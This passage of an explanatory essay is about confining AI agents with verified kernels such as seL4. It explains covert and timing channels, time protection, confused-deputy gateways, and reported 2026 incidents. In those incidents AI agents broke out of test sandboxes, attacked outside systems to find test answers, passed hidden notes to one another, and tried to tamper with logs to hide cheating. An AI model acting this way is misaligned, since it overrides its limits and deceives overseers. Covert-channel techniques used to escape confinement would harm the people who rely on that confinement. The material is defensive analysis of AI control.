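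Amazon already has a verified isolation layer in commercial use. The hypervisor on its cloud servers used to enforce the separation between customers, among other jobs. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains how engineers moved that job into a small program, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and removed the rest of the hypervisor's direct access to customers' memory. The hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and when they run, but it must go through the engine for any operation that touches a customer's data. The engine is always on for servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor.

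Amazon's proof of its Nitro Isolation Engine has about 330,000 lines and, like seL4's, uses Isabelle/HOL. It covers functional correctness, confidentiality and integrity. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof applies to the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. seL4 on 64-bit Arm has to trust its compiler too. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on Amazon's proof, report that it does not yet cover the management of devices on the PCI bus, the standard connection for network cards and GPUs. seL4's proof also has a gap around devices. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the engine's code and proofs, while anyone can already download seL4's.

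A Graviton5 server is the easier choice for isolating an AI agent this year, since the isolation is built into the machine. However, it only separates whole virtual machines, so it does not keep an agent from passwords stored in the same one. The Fraunhofer Institute AISEC in Germany is working on adding that separation by running seL4 as the guest in a virtual machine whose memory an AMD processor encrypts so that the cloud provider cannot read it. Its researchers planned to show the system starting up at the 2026 summit, and were still building the feature that lets customers check remotely which software the machine is running.

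## Timing channels and time protection

Suppose Alice runs two AI agents in separate guests on seL4, one to read her contracts and one to browse the web, with no channel between them. Neither can access the other's memory, but they take turns on the same processor, and the speed of one depends partly on what the other has just done. The contract agent can slow the browsing agent in a pattern, which the browsing agent can measure and post online. Lampson described such signals in 1973 and expected them to be slow. On modern processors they can carry hundreds of bits per second.

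### Sending a message through a cache

Programs cannot inspect the processor's caches, but they can time their own reads, and a read takes longer when the data is no longer in a cache and has to come from main memory. In a technique called prime and probe, a sender and a receiver take turns on one processor core:

1. The receiver reads a block of its own memory that is large enough to fill the cache.
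2. The receiver's turn ends, and the kernel switches to the sender. To send the number *s*, the sender reads *s* lines of its own memory. (A line is the smallest unit that a cache stores.) Each of them pushes one of the receiver's lines out of the cache.
3. The kernel switches back, and the receiver times itself reading its block again. If a read takes *h* cycles when the line is in the cache and *m* cycles when it is not, the block now takes *s* × (*m* − *h*) cycles longer. The receiver can work out *s* from the delay.

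Neither program uses anything for which it lacks a capability, so seL4 allows every step.

Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues tried this on an experimental version of seL4 running on Ariane, a simple open processor (*Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core*, 2020). The receiver learned about 1.7 bits per round. With turns of one millisecond, the two programs complete 500 rounds a second, which gives 833 bits per second. At that rate, a 1,024-bit encryption key leaks in just over a second, and a more efficient encoding would be faster. Other parts of the core leaked too. The strongest signal came from the branch predictor, which records a program's recent choices so that the processor can predict the next ones.

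### Accidental and deliberate leaks

In a side channel, a program leaks information unintentionally. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019) reproduced a well-known attack on an old version of the encryption program GnuPG. To decrypt a file, GnuPG performed a long series of squarings, with extra work between them wherever the key had a one. A spy program on another core monitored the part of the shared cache that held the squaring code. Long gaps between squarings indicated ones and short gaps indicated zeros, so the spy program could recover the key.

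In a covert channel, the sender leaks information on purpose. Security engineers have traditionally considered this the lesser threat because it requires malicious code inside the protected program. Confinement of an untrusted AI is meant to address this threat, since the AI may want to leak information, can choose its own code, and can repeat a message until it gets through.

The usual remedy for side channels is to rewrite software so that its timing does not depend on secrets such as encryption keys. This also fails here, because a hostile sender cannot be expected to cooperate, so the kernel and the hardware have to close the channel. A defence that stops a deliberate sender also stops accidental leaks by the same route, so researchers usually test against deliberate senders.

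The contract agent can leak information through a covert channel only if something else on the machine can receive the signal and communicate with the outside world. The browsing agent is an obvious receiver, especially if both agents run the same model. An honest program might also serve as one. If a web server shares the processor with the AI, its response times could vary with what the AI does, and an outsider could measure them.

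An AI can also use a side channel to spy on other programs. Alice's document assistant holds no passwords, but it might try to work out the mail gateway's encryption key by timing its own reads.

### Why the confidentiality proof does not help

The model behind seL4's confidentiality theorem has neither caches nor clock time, so two states that look identical to the contract agent in the model can make it run at different speeds on a real processor. Heiser and Klein (2019) acknowledged in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* that the verification therefore supports no claims about timing channels.

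The theorem excludes Lampson's storage channels, as long as they run through state that the kernel tracks. Excluding them matters because they are often faster and more reliable than timing channels. The theorem does not cover channels through the hardware that makes processors fast.

### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre, attacks from 2018, also depend on cache timing. They exploit work that a processor does in advance and then discards. This work leaves traces in the cache, from which the attacker can reconstruct data it is not allowed to read.

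With Meltdown, a program on many Intel processors could read the kernel's memory. When the program tried to read a forbidden byte, the processor eventually blocked the read, but first it passed the byte to the program's next instructions, which loaded one of 256 places in memory depending on the byte's value. The program then timed a load from each place, and the fast one revealed the byte. The attack did not depend on an error in the kernel, so a correct kernel did not prevent it. The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware enforces the memory tables, but these processors enforced them only after the program's instructions had used the byte.

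A Spectre attack makes a non-malicious program leak data. Suppose the mail gateway checks that a number from the assistant falls within a list before it looks up that entry. The assistant sends many valid numbers, and the processor starts predicting that the check will pass. Then the assistant sends a number that points beyond the end of the list, to the gateway's encryption key. The processor looks up the entry before the check has finished and uses the result to load something else. It discards the results of both steps when the check fails, but the assistant can still infer from the cache what was loaded. The gateway's code could leak this way even with a complete proof of correctness, because under the rules of the programming language the forbidden lookup never happened.

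Kernels dealt with Meltdown by unmapping most of their own memory while user programs run. Spectre is harder to eliminate because almost any program contains checks that an attacker might exploit. But an attacker in another security domain still needs a timing channel to see the result. If the kernel closed those channels, cross-domain Spectre attacks would fail regardless of the victim's code.

### Five measures against timing leaks

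Ge and colleagues proposed that the operating system provide time protection, a set of mechanisms analogous to memory protection that together stop one domain's activity from affecting how fast another runs. Every piece of hardware that two domains share must be either divided between them or reset whenever the processor switches from one to the other. They built these mechanisms into an experimental version of seL4.

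**Flushing.** At each switch between domains, the kernel clears the state inside the processor core: the first-level (L1) caches, the translation lookaside buffer and the branch predictor. The kernel cannot divide this state between domains because programs access it through virtual addresses, which they choose.

**Colouring.** Larger caches would take too long to clear, so the kernel divides them. Part of a physical address determines where in the cache its data can go, and pages that compete for the same places have the same *colour*. A cache of size *S* with *w* places for each line and pages of size *P* has *S*/(*wP*) colours. The 256-kilobyte second-level (L2) cache on the Intel chip that the group tested has 8 colours, since *w* = 8 and pages are 4 kilobytes. If Alice's two agents get memory of different colours, neither can push the other's data out of that cache.

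Both domains also run the kernel's code, which leaves traces in the cache. In one test, the sender signalled by making one of three system calls or none, and the receiver watched the part of the cache that the kernel used. This leaked 395 bits per second even though the programs had separate cache colours. Ge and colleagues therefore gave each domain its own copy of the kernel, in memory of that domain's colour, and the leak fell below what they could measure. Each copy takes roughly 100 kilobytes per core.

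seL4 suits this better than Linux does. Programs supply the memory for the kernel's records about them, so colouring the untyped memory colours those records too. Only about 9.5 kilobytes per core remain shared on Intel processors, and the kernel loads all of that at every switch so that it is always in the same condition. Creating a kernel copy requires a capability, which the first program can withhold from everyone else.

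Clearing a cache takes longer when it holds more changed data, because the processor must first write that data back to memory. A sender could use this delay as a signal, which carried 1.4 bits per turn on an Arm chip. The kernel therefore pads each switch by waiting until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next domain. That time must be long enough for the worst case, and the tests used about 60 microseconds.

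A sender can signal a receiver by setting a device's timer to go off at a chosen moment during the receiver's turn. This channel carried 0.9 bits per turn until the kernel blocked interrupts from other domains.

### Leakage and cost

To measure a leak, Ge and colleagues estimated the *mutual information* between the number sent, *S*, and the time that the receiver measured, *T*:

*M* = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *S*)

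Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the measured time, in bits, and *H*(*T* | *S*) is the uncertainty that remains once the number sent is known. If the two are equal, the time carries no information about the number. Noise makes *M* slightly positive even without a leak, so they shuffled the data at random many times to see how large *M* could get by chance. They counted a channel as open only if *M* for the unshuffled data was larger than that.

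| Shared hardware | Intel, unprotected (bits per round) | Intel, time protection | Arm, unprotected (bits per round) | Arm, time protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 4.0 | No leak found | 2.0 | No leak found |
| L1 instruction cache | 0.3 | No leak found | 2.5 | No leak found |
| Translation lookaside buffer | 2.3 | No leak found | 0.6 | No leak found |
| Branch targets | 1.5 | No leak found | 0.008 | No leak found |
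| Branch history | 1.0 | No leak found | 1.0 | No leak found |
| L2 cache | 2.7 | 0.05 | Not reported | Not reported |

The remaining leak on Intel came mostly from the prefetcher, a circuit that predicts which data a program will need next. The kernel could not reset it without too much slowdown. At 500 rounds a second, a leak of 0.05 bits per round is about 25 bits per second, which would leak a 256-bit key in about ten seconds.

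The protection added little overhead. A switch between domains took about 30 microseconds, or 0.3% of a 10-millisecond turn, whereas clearing every cache took 3% to 4%. The loss of cache space slowed programs more. Programs that had half the cache colours and padded switches ran 3.4% slower on average on the Intel chip and 1.1% slower on the Arm chip. The worst slowdowns were 11% and 7%, respectively.

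The larger drawback is that a confined program cannot run at the same time as other domains. All cores use the same connection to main memory, so a sender on one core can vary how much of its capacity it uses, and a receiver on another core can detect the change. Ge and colleagues knew of no mainstream hardware that could divide this capacity strictly enough, so they assumed that only one domain runs at a time, across all cores. On a large server, everything outside the AI's domain would have to stop while the AI ran. Guillotine's separate cores and memory would avoid some of this sharing between the AI and its overseer.

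Time protection also would not have stopped Meltdown, because a Meltdown attacker both leaves the traces and reads them during its own turn. It does not separate programs within one domain either, so if Alice puts the assistant and the gateway in the same domain to keep her design simple, a Spectre attack on the gateway could still work.

### The fence.t instruction

Ge and colleagues concluded that processors need a proper way to reset their hidden state. RISC-V allows anyone to add instructions, so a group at ETH Zurich, working with Heiser, added one called fence.t (for "temporal fence") to Ariane.

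Their 2020 paper confirmed that software alone could not close the leak. Having the kernel fill the data cache with its own data twice at each switch removed only about 70% of the leak and took some 52,000 cycles, compared with 1,180 for an ordinary switch. An early version of fence.t, which cleared the caches and the branch predictor, left a small leak. The group traced it to minor circuits such as the one that picks which cache line to discard next. When fence.t cleared those as well, they found no leak in any of the five places they tested, and a switch took only about 320 cycles more than usual.

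Finding such circuits one by one is risky because missing even one can leave a leak. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022) instead describe a processor that resets everything in the core except a few items that programs need to run correctly, such as registers. A version that cleared only known circuits still leaked occasionally, partly because the clear signal reached them at different moments. The researchers detected no leaks with the full reset.

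fence.t also does the padding. Without it, the instruction made matters worse, because the time it took to clear the cache revealed almost the maximum of 8 bits per turn. With padding, a switch took about 3,000 extra cycles on a version of the core that writes changed data to memory at once, and 21,000 on a version that saves it up. At a billion cycles and a thousand switches per second, that is 0.3% or 2.1% of the processor's time. The extra circuits took up less than half a percent of the core's area.

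Ariane runs instructions strictly in order, while faster processors reorder them and have far more hidden state. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) applies the idea to the open version of T-Head's C910, the processor on which researchers found GhostWrite. Simply resetting the C910 would corrupt running programs, because it moves registers around internally and keeps a hidden table of their locations. The kernel therefore saves all the registers to memory, resets the core and loads them back. The C910 already had instructions for most of the clearing, so the design adds only one. The three leaks tested disappeared, and programs ran 1.0% slower on average.

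These were prototypes on reprogrammable chips running at 50 megahertz, but they remove what would be the main objection to building such an instruction, its overhead. They do not close timing channels through the connection to main memory, because fence.t resets only a core.

### The unfinished proof

Measurements can miss a leak, so Heiser's group wants to prove time protection, as it did for the rest of seL4's security.

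An exact model of a modern processor's timing is not feasible, because manufacturers keep the details secret and the model would be too complicated to reason about. Heiser and Klein suggested that if the hardware divides or resets everything that affects timing, it is enough to know which parts of memory each domain can affect, without knowing how long an operation takes.

Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, turned this into mathematics. For each domain *d* they define a set *TA*(*d*) of "touched addresses", which contains every address that the domain, or the kernel working for it, might access. The set can be much too large, so long as it stays within the domain's own share of memory, *P*(*d*):

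*TA*(*d*) ⊆ *P*(*d*)

If this always holds and the hardware satisfies a written contract, then no sequence of accesses within the set can affect another domain's timing. The contract requires the hardware to divide the outer caches by colour, reset the core on request and pad the time. Using a set also avoids the problem that refinement can break confidentiality, because the result still holds if the C code touches fewer addresses than the set contains or touches them in a different order.

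The 2023 work proved this for a general model, separate from the main seL4 proofs. The proof covers only one core and only domains that do not communicate. The work stopped when its Australian grant ran out, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*. It resumed after Germany's cybersecurity agency announced funding for the PISTIs-V project in January 2025. A Munich company, PlanV, is verifying the hardware for fence.t.

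*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, July 2026) reported that the proof for the kernel's abstract specification was in progress, as was the work of extending it to the C code. Two months later, *Where are we with time protection?* (Sison, 2026) reported that a new approach had removed the main cause of damage to seL4's existing correctness proofs, which had been a serious obstacle. So anyone who needs time protection in 2026 has to use an experimental kernel without a finished proof, on hardware that mostly does not meet the contract.

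### Messages that go only one way

Alice can't isolate her assistant completely, because it has to receive documents. She might want a one-way channel, often called a data diode, that lets the supervisor send documents to the assistant but lets the assistant send nothing back. Ordinary seL4 can provide this channel by giving the supervisor write access to a shared page and the assistant read-only access.

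Timing breaks the one-way rule. If the assistant reads the shared page, or reads enough of it to push other parts out of the cache, the supervisor's next access to that page is faster or slower. The assistant can therefore send a bit by reading the page or leaving it alone. Colouring doesn't help, since both domains use the same page.

Varun Sethu, a student in Heiser's group, compared several remedies. Copying the data between separate pages is slow, and reserving colours for shared memory wastes cache space. Loading other data to push the shared data out of the cache still leaks information. Sethu concluded in *A usable system model for time protection* that a more efficient design needed either new hardware or a different way of dividing the cache. The group has since moved to Cheshire, an open RISC-V design whose hardware can divide the last-level cache into sections that can be cleared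 one at a time. In 2026 the group was adding the padding for clearing, and the proof that such channels are one-way was not yet complete.

Even perfect time protection would not cover the timing of messages that Alice permits. If the assistant may choose which second of an hour to send an email in, its choice carries log₂ 3,600, or nearly 12, bits, even if a person has approved every word of the email. The gateway can prevent this by sending mail only on the hour, which is a form of Lampson's masking.

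### What a slow channel can carry

How much a leak matters depends on its speed and the size of the secret. The table assumes a 2,000-character page and a large model with a terabyte of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

| Speed of the leak | 256-bit key | Page of text | Terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 4.4 hours | 250,000 years |
| 25 bits per second | 10 seconds | 11 minutes | 10,000 years |
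| 1,000 bits per second | A quarter of a second | 16 seconds | 250 years |
| 1 million bits per second | Under a millisecond | 0.02 seconds | 3 months |

The weights are fairly safe from the channels that these researchers measured, at least on one machine, because an AI would need to leak about 250,000 bits per second to get a terabyte out in a year. The tests used simple codes, so the measured rates are not upper limits. A thousand machines that each leaked a different part at 1,000 bits per second would finish in three months, but they would need a thousand receivers and be hard to hide.

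Keys and passwords are in much more danger because they are short and often stay valid for years. If an attacker has already copied the weights in encrypted form, leaking the 256-bit key is as bad as leaking the full terabyte. A single bit can reveal whether a company has accepted a takeover offer, or tell another copy of the AI to act now.

Alice can therefore gain a lot from simple precautions while she waits for better processors. She can keep long-lived keys off the machine that runs the agents and replace other keys often. If a channel carries 1 bit per second and she replaces a 256-bit key every minute, at most 60 of its bits can leak before it expires. At the 833 bits per second that Ariane leaked without protection, all 256 bits would escape in about a third of a second.

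## The risk in what people allow an AI to do

Time protection would close routes that nobody meant to open, but Alice's assistant would still have the routes she opened on purpose. The kernel enforces whatever access policy people give it, sensible or not, and the seL4 Foundation limits its claims to "a correctly configured seL4-based system". An AI on seL4 can do everything its capabilities permit, and everything it can get other components to do by sending them messages.

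The integrity theorem limits what the AI does directly, but it helps much less with what other components do at the AI's request. This is because the theorem, as Sewell, Winwood and colleagues present it in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, attributes each change to the component whose thread is running when the processor enters the kernel. If the assistant asks the mail gateway to send a contract to a stranger, the gateway's thread passes the email to the network driver. The theorem counts this as the gateway's action, even though the gateway is using the assistant's processor time. The policy lets the assistant message the gateway and lets the gateway message the driver, so the stranger receives the contract without any component exceeding its authority.

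Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to estimate how far a program's influence can spread. The cautious way considers only which programs hold which tokens and assumes that every program will behave as harmfully as it can. By that estimate, the assistant can send any text to anyone, because the gateway can. A tighter estimate also considers how some of the programs behave, which requires understanding them. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of such limits, using a small model of a programming language.

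For the assistant, the tighter estimate depends on the gateway's code. The assistant's reach through the gateway is the set of emails that it could cause the gateway to send:

reach = { *e* : for some request *r*, the gateway responds to *r* by sending *e* }

The definition covers every possible request because a hijacked assistant might send any of them. The kernel limits what the gateway can do, and the gateway's author decides how much of that the assistant can do.

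### A deputy with two masters

A gateway can be free of malicious code and memory errors and still do something its owner would never want. Heiser's example of a compiler that overwrites a password file is a version of a real incident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy describes it in *The Confused Deputy*.

Tymshare's compiler collected statistics on how customers used the programming language and wrote them to a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it the right to write files there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had the right to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

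Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when written, and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler a new right for an unrelated purpose. The compiler "serves two masters", with some rights from the customer and some from the operators, and could not keep them apart. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two sets of rights to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. A capability removes the confusion because it names a file and permits writing to it, so the compiler cannot use one master's rights on the other's file by mistake.

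seL4's own objects work this way, but to seL4 an email address is only text. If the assistant writes an address in the outbox and the gateway uses its own network access to send mail there, the assistant supplies the name and the gateway supplies the right, as at Tymshare. The gateway's rule for client 17 prevents the problem only as long as the rule is correct. A designer working directly with seL4 could instead give the assistant a separate badged token for each recipient. A call with badge 17 would mean "send this to Alice", and a call with badge 18 would mean "send this to the accountant". The assistant would have no way to name a stranger, and the gateway would never have to read an address that the assistant wrote.

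Hardy's point about new rights applies to the gateway too. Suppose Alice later lets the gateway read all her files so that another program can attach them to emails by name. The assistant's capabilities haven't changed, and it still has access to only one folder, but it can now have the gateway attach her tax return. It would be safer to make each program copy its attachments into its own outbox, since a program can copy only what it can already read.

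The assistant is a deputy too. It has Alice's permission to read documents and send mail, but it also takes in text from the documents' authors, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish her instructions from ones hidden in a contract. According to Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), AI agents will multiply such deputies "at superhuman rates". Capabilities can't make the model tell these instructions apart, but they limit what either Alice or a document's author can get the assistant to do.

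### Three mail gateways

Alice could choose a gateway that sends any email, one that sends only to a fixed list of recipients, or one that holds each email until a person approves it. The table shows what a hijacked assistant could do with each.

| Attempt | Sends anything | Fixed recipients | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the folder to a stranger | Works | Fails | Works if the approver misses it |
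| Write to Alice's bank in her name | Works | Works only if the bank is on the list | Works if the approver misses it |
| Send one client's contract to another client | Works | Works if both clients are on the list | Works if the approver misses it |
| Send Alice a false summary | Works | Works | Works unless the approver also reads the contract |
| Hide a short message in the wording | Works | Works if someone on the list knows to look for it | Works, because a person can rarely see it |

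With the gateway that sends anything, the main limit on theft is speed. The outbox holds 4,096 bytes and the folder 16 megabytes, so the assistant needs 4,096 emails to send the whole folder, which takes just over an hour at one email a second. A limit of 20 emails a day would stretch this to nearly seven months. It would protect a single secret much less well, because a 20-page contract fits in about ten emails, half the daily limit.

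A fixed list of recipients prevents the assistant from emailing a stranger, but Alice's mail program may still send the stranger data. Many mail programs fetch images from the web when someone opens a message, and an image's web address can contain text. The assistant could put a paragraph of the contract into an image's address, and Alice's computer would send it to the stranger's server when she opened the message. OpenAI found that some of its AI agents had learned to leave messages for one another in web addresses during training. The gateway should therefore send only plain text and remove any links.

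The recipients on the list may also act on what they receive. If Alice's accountant uses software that automatically pays invoices emailed from her address, the assistant can spend her money by emailing an invoice, even though it has no access to a bank account. The kernel's policy does not describe this effect because it happens outside the machine.

Human approval is the most flexible of the three, but the approver has to see exactly what the gateway will send, rather than the assistant's description of it. The gateway also has to copy the email into its own memory before showing it to anyone. Alice's assistant pauses until the gateway replies, but a person may take hours to answer, and a designer might let the assistant keep working while it waits. Without a private copy, the assistant could then change the text after the person approved it.

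What the approver does after catching a harmful email matters as much as how many they catch. Suppose Alice spots 95% of harmful emails. If she only deletes the ones she spots, an assistant that tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). If she stops the assistant the first time she spots one, the chance is 5%, because it can succeed only if she misses its first attempt.

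### Mistakes in the policy

Even when the kernel works perfectly, harm can still come from a mistake in the policy, a policy broader than the task, a task that needs dangerous access, or people persuaded by the AI's output. In 2026, several AI systems broke out of tests or misused their access, and these incidents help show what a verified kernel would have changed.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' real systems. The models were taking hacking tests built by an outside partner, in which they had to find a secret on a target machine. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the partner's test environments had been isolated as intended. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the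 tests, but the models pursued the tasks recklessly and tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real.

seL4 might have helped, depending on the kind of mistake. If someone forgets an entry in Microkit's file, a component lacks access, which is usually a safe way to fail. On many other systems, forgetting a setting leaves access open.

But the hacking tests needed a network, because the target was on another machine. On seL4, the model would have had a channel to a network driver, and the kernel has no information about what the cable connects to. If someone had connected that network to the internet, the proofs about the kernel would still have held while the model attacked strangers' machines. A gateway that forwarded traffic only to the target's address would have blocked the attacks, as long as its author had the address right. Before the test, the operators could also have run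 a program in the model's place that tried to reach the internet, and cancelled the test if it succeeded.

### Access broader than the task

OpenAI's incident in July 2026 also involved a hacking test. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software through a package service, a program on OpenAI's network that fetches software from public sites and keeps copies. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in this service to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

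The service was a confused deputy. The sandboxes could not send requests to the outside world but the service could, and the agents got it to send requests for them. Weeks earlier, agents had begun using the service to leave notes for one another. They shared a login and could store files there, so they did not need to exploit a flaw.

The Stack, a technology news site, reported that, according to OpenAI's disclosures up to that point, the design of the sandboxes was not the problem. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated and reported the flaw in the package service, but it did not claim that the sandbox design was sound. OpenAI's later technical report gives reasons to doubt that it was. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine containing their sandbox. Ten days later, agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to break out of a container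 and take control of the underlying machine, although this was not part of the attack on Hugging Face.

A verified kernel would probably have made both break-outs harder. On seL4, an agent that exploits a flaw in a guest's copy of Linux gains control of that guest only. But a verified kernel alone would not have kept the agents off the internet. They first reached a public website on 8 July, a day before any of them took over a virtual machine. One of the agents that later took over a virtual machine tried to go online from it, and OpenAI's network controls stopped the agent until it went through the package service.

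A different policy would have helped more. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that the agents did not need access to the service at all. People, or other agents, could have put the requested packages in a read-only location. seL4 supports this, since a supervisor can give agents read-only access to the memory that holds the packages. The integrity theorem would then guarantee that no agent could change the packages or leave notes there for another agent. However, an agent would have to wait when it needed a new package. It could also still pass messages through its requests, because a package name can contain a message. OpenAI's agents later hid notes in folder names.

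### Dangerous tasks and persuasive answers

Some tasks require giving an AI dangerous access. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that an Anthropic model took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Under a policy that allowed this access, seL4 would have delivered every message the model sent.

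Ordinary tasks can raise the same problem. An agent that pays Alice's bills must be able to spend her money, and one that maintains her web server needs access that would also let it break the server. She can cap the payments, keep backups the agent cannot reach, and have the agent prepare changes on a copy of the server for her to install. These measures limit the damage, but the agent can still do the job badly. For some tasks, it is sensible not to give an AI access at all.

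An AI's answer may do harm even if the AI has no access beyond the channel that delivers it. If the assistant wrongly tells Alice that a contract contains no penalty clause and she signs it, every component has still followed the policy. Peterson and colleagues listed users among the levels at which computer systems are vulnerable, alongside hardware and operating systems. Software that reads an AI's text can also be misled. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the record of its most serious incident, the monitor missed the attack because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated.

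### Narrower grants that end

Designers can reduce most of these risks by granting less access for less time. Sewell and colleagues describe a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks, and data must not leak between them. The router inside the device is a full, untrusted copy of Linux. When the user switches networks, a small manager program destroys the router and starts a fresh one with access only to the new network. Alice could do the same by starting a new assistant for each client. An assistant that had never seen the other clients' documents could not email them to the wrong person.

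Temporary grants need a way to end, but seL4's Revoke command usually does not let Bob's program take back a token it has passed to Carol's. Miller and Shapiro describe a remedy called the caretaker, which they trace to Redell's 1974 work. Bob's program gives Carol's a token for a small forwarding program instead of one for the object itself. The forwarder passes on every message until Bob's program switches it off. Similar programs can let only certain kinds of message through.

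Withdrawing an AI's access helps little if it soon gets the same broad access back. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of its package service. OpenAI took the service offline, withdrew the agents' login and rebuilt the service with some restrictions. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service.

An AI that cannot finish its task within its limits may also test those limits harder. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its hacking test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board. During training in May, an agent that lacked a file it needed tried to break through the package service to get it. Designers should check that the task is possible with the access they grant and give the agent a way to ask a person for more, without granting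 everything it might want.

### Policies that people can review

Sewell and colleagues note that a system with large components can easily contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities, far too many for anyone to check by hand. Labels make the policy much shorter, and the policy for the device with two networks fits in a diagram with a dozen labels. A person can read such a diagram and judge whether each arrow should be there. Alice's system would need about as many labels.

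The diagram shows only what components can do directly, so a reviewer who wants to know who can read the folder also has to look at the programs that pass information on. Miller and Shapiro make this point about an earlier proposal to give a security officer a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. The list would leave out anyone who reached the object through a forwarder, so programmers who followed good practice and used caretakers would make it less useful.

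Gateway rules also tend to grow. When Hardy last wrote down Tymshare's conditions for letting a program open a file, they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Each new permission created security problems in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke programs that had worked. A mail gateway could develop the same problems if Alice keeps adding exceptions for particular clients, days or types of attachment. Separate tokens for separate recipients help by moving some of the conditions from the gateway's code into the policy, where a reviewer can see them.

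### Proofs about the gateway

The device with two networks also shows how a proof could cover a whole system. Sewell's group had already shown that the device keeps the networks apart if the initial setup matches the policy, the kernel enforces the policy, and the manager program behaves correctly, so nobody has to examine the router's millions of lines of Linux code.

The same argument works for Alice, with the assistant in place of the router and the gateway in place of the manager. The kernel's part is proved on some processors, and the tools that set up the system have partial proofs. Someone would still have to prove the gateway correct, which is realistic if it is small. In the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit programme, Andrew Ruef of the Institute for Defense Analyses describes a system that lets people work with a display from a different security domain. Only one component, a minimal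 broker, has access to both domains.

A simple theorem about the gateway might be: for every request with badge *b*, and every email *e* that the gateway sends in response,

recipients(*e*) ⊆ allowed(*b*)

"Recipients" is hard to define. An email can have copy and blind-copy lines as well as a "To" line. If the assistant can put a line break in the subject, a mail server may treat the next line as another list of recipients. A proof that covered only the "To" line would be valid, but the contract could still reach a stranger. The no-fly-zone rule had the same kind of gap because it checked only waypoints.

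Moon and Varshney proved a similar property of an AI agent's framework, and they include the policy itself among the things that people must still trust. A computer can check that a gateway follows its rule, but only a person can decide whether the rule is what Alice wants. Proofs about separate parts can also miss problems in how the parts interact. Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, warns in the summit programme that a system can remain unpredictable even if every component behaves as proved.

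### Logs and alarms

seL4 reports faults, such as a call through an empty slot, but in normal use it does not record the calls that succeed. An assistant that misuses a permitted channel therefore leaves no trace in the kernel. The gateway has to keep its own log, in memory that the assistant cannot write, and the integrity theorem then ensures that the assistant cannot alter past entries directly. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs, to hide cheating from an automated grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors relied on.

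A log reveals an incident only if someone searches it. Anthropic found its first three incidents in July 2026 by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The review missed a set of runs that also had internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for simple signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. It found no other cases as serious. A gateway can check addresses while the AI is running and refuse the first connection to one that is not on its list. The AI cannot get around this check by giving a misleading explanation, because the check uses only the address.

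Someone also has to act on an alarm. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Staff traced it to the hacking test and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. They decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause any activity that triggers an alert from its AI monitors if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

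## The cost of proof and the obstacles to adoption

Someone could prove Alice's mail gateway correct, but most software has no such proof, mainly because proofs have taken so much work. seL4's first proof took about 20 person-years for a kernel of fewer than 10,000 lines, and its writers had to understand both operating systems and proof assistants. The work continues after the first proof, because a change to the code can break it. Adding one-time reply capabilities to seL4, for example, took about a person-year of new proofs, and ordinary software may change every day.

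A verified kernel also needs drivers and applications, and nearly all existing ones are unverified. The software company Galois recently had to verify an Ethernet driver for a system already in use. Heiser's group has designed a language, Pancake, for writing drivers that are easier to verify, but it was too new for the project's deadline and budget, so Galois verified the existing C driver. To do this, its engineers had to replace seL4's system calls with simplified versions, according to the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit programme.

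Language models have made proofs much cheaper to write. They have done less to replace the software that people already use.

### Proving seL4's theorems a second time

seL4's proofs contain about 20,000 theorems, which researchers now use to test AI. They hide the human proof of a theorem and ask a model to write a new one, which Isabelle then checks. In an early test, GPT-4 proved 27% of 340 selected theorems. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, report 51.67% on a different set of 660, using a model small enough for a company to run on its own machines.

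He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, reached 77.6% on a third set, where an earlier system had proved 88 of 1,077 theorems. Their system searches for a proof one step at a time:

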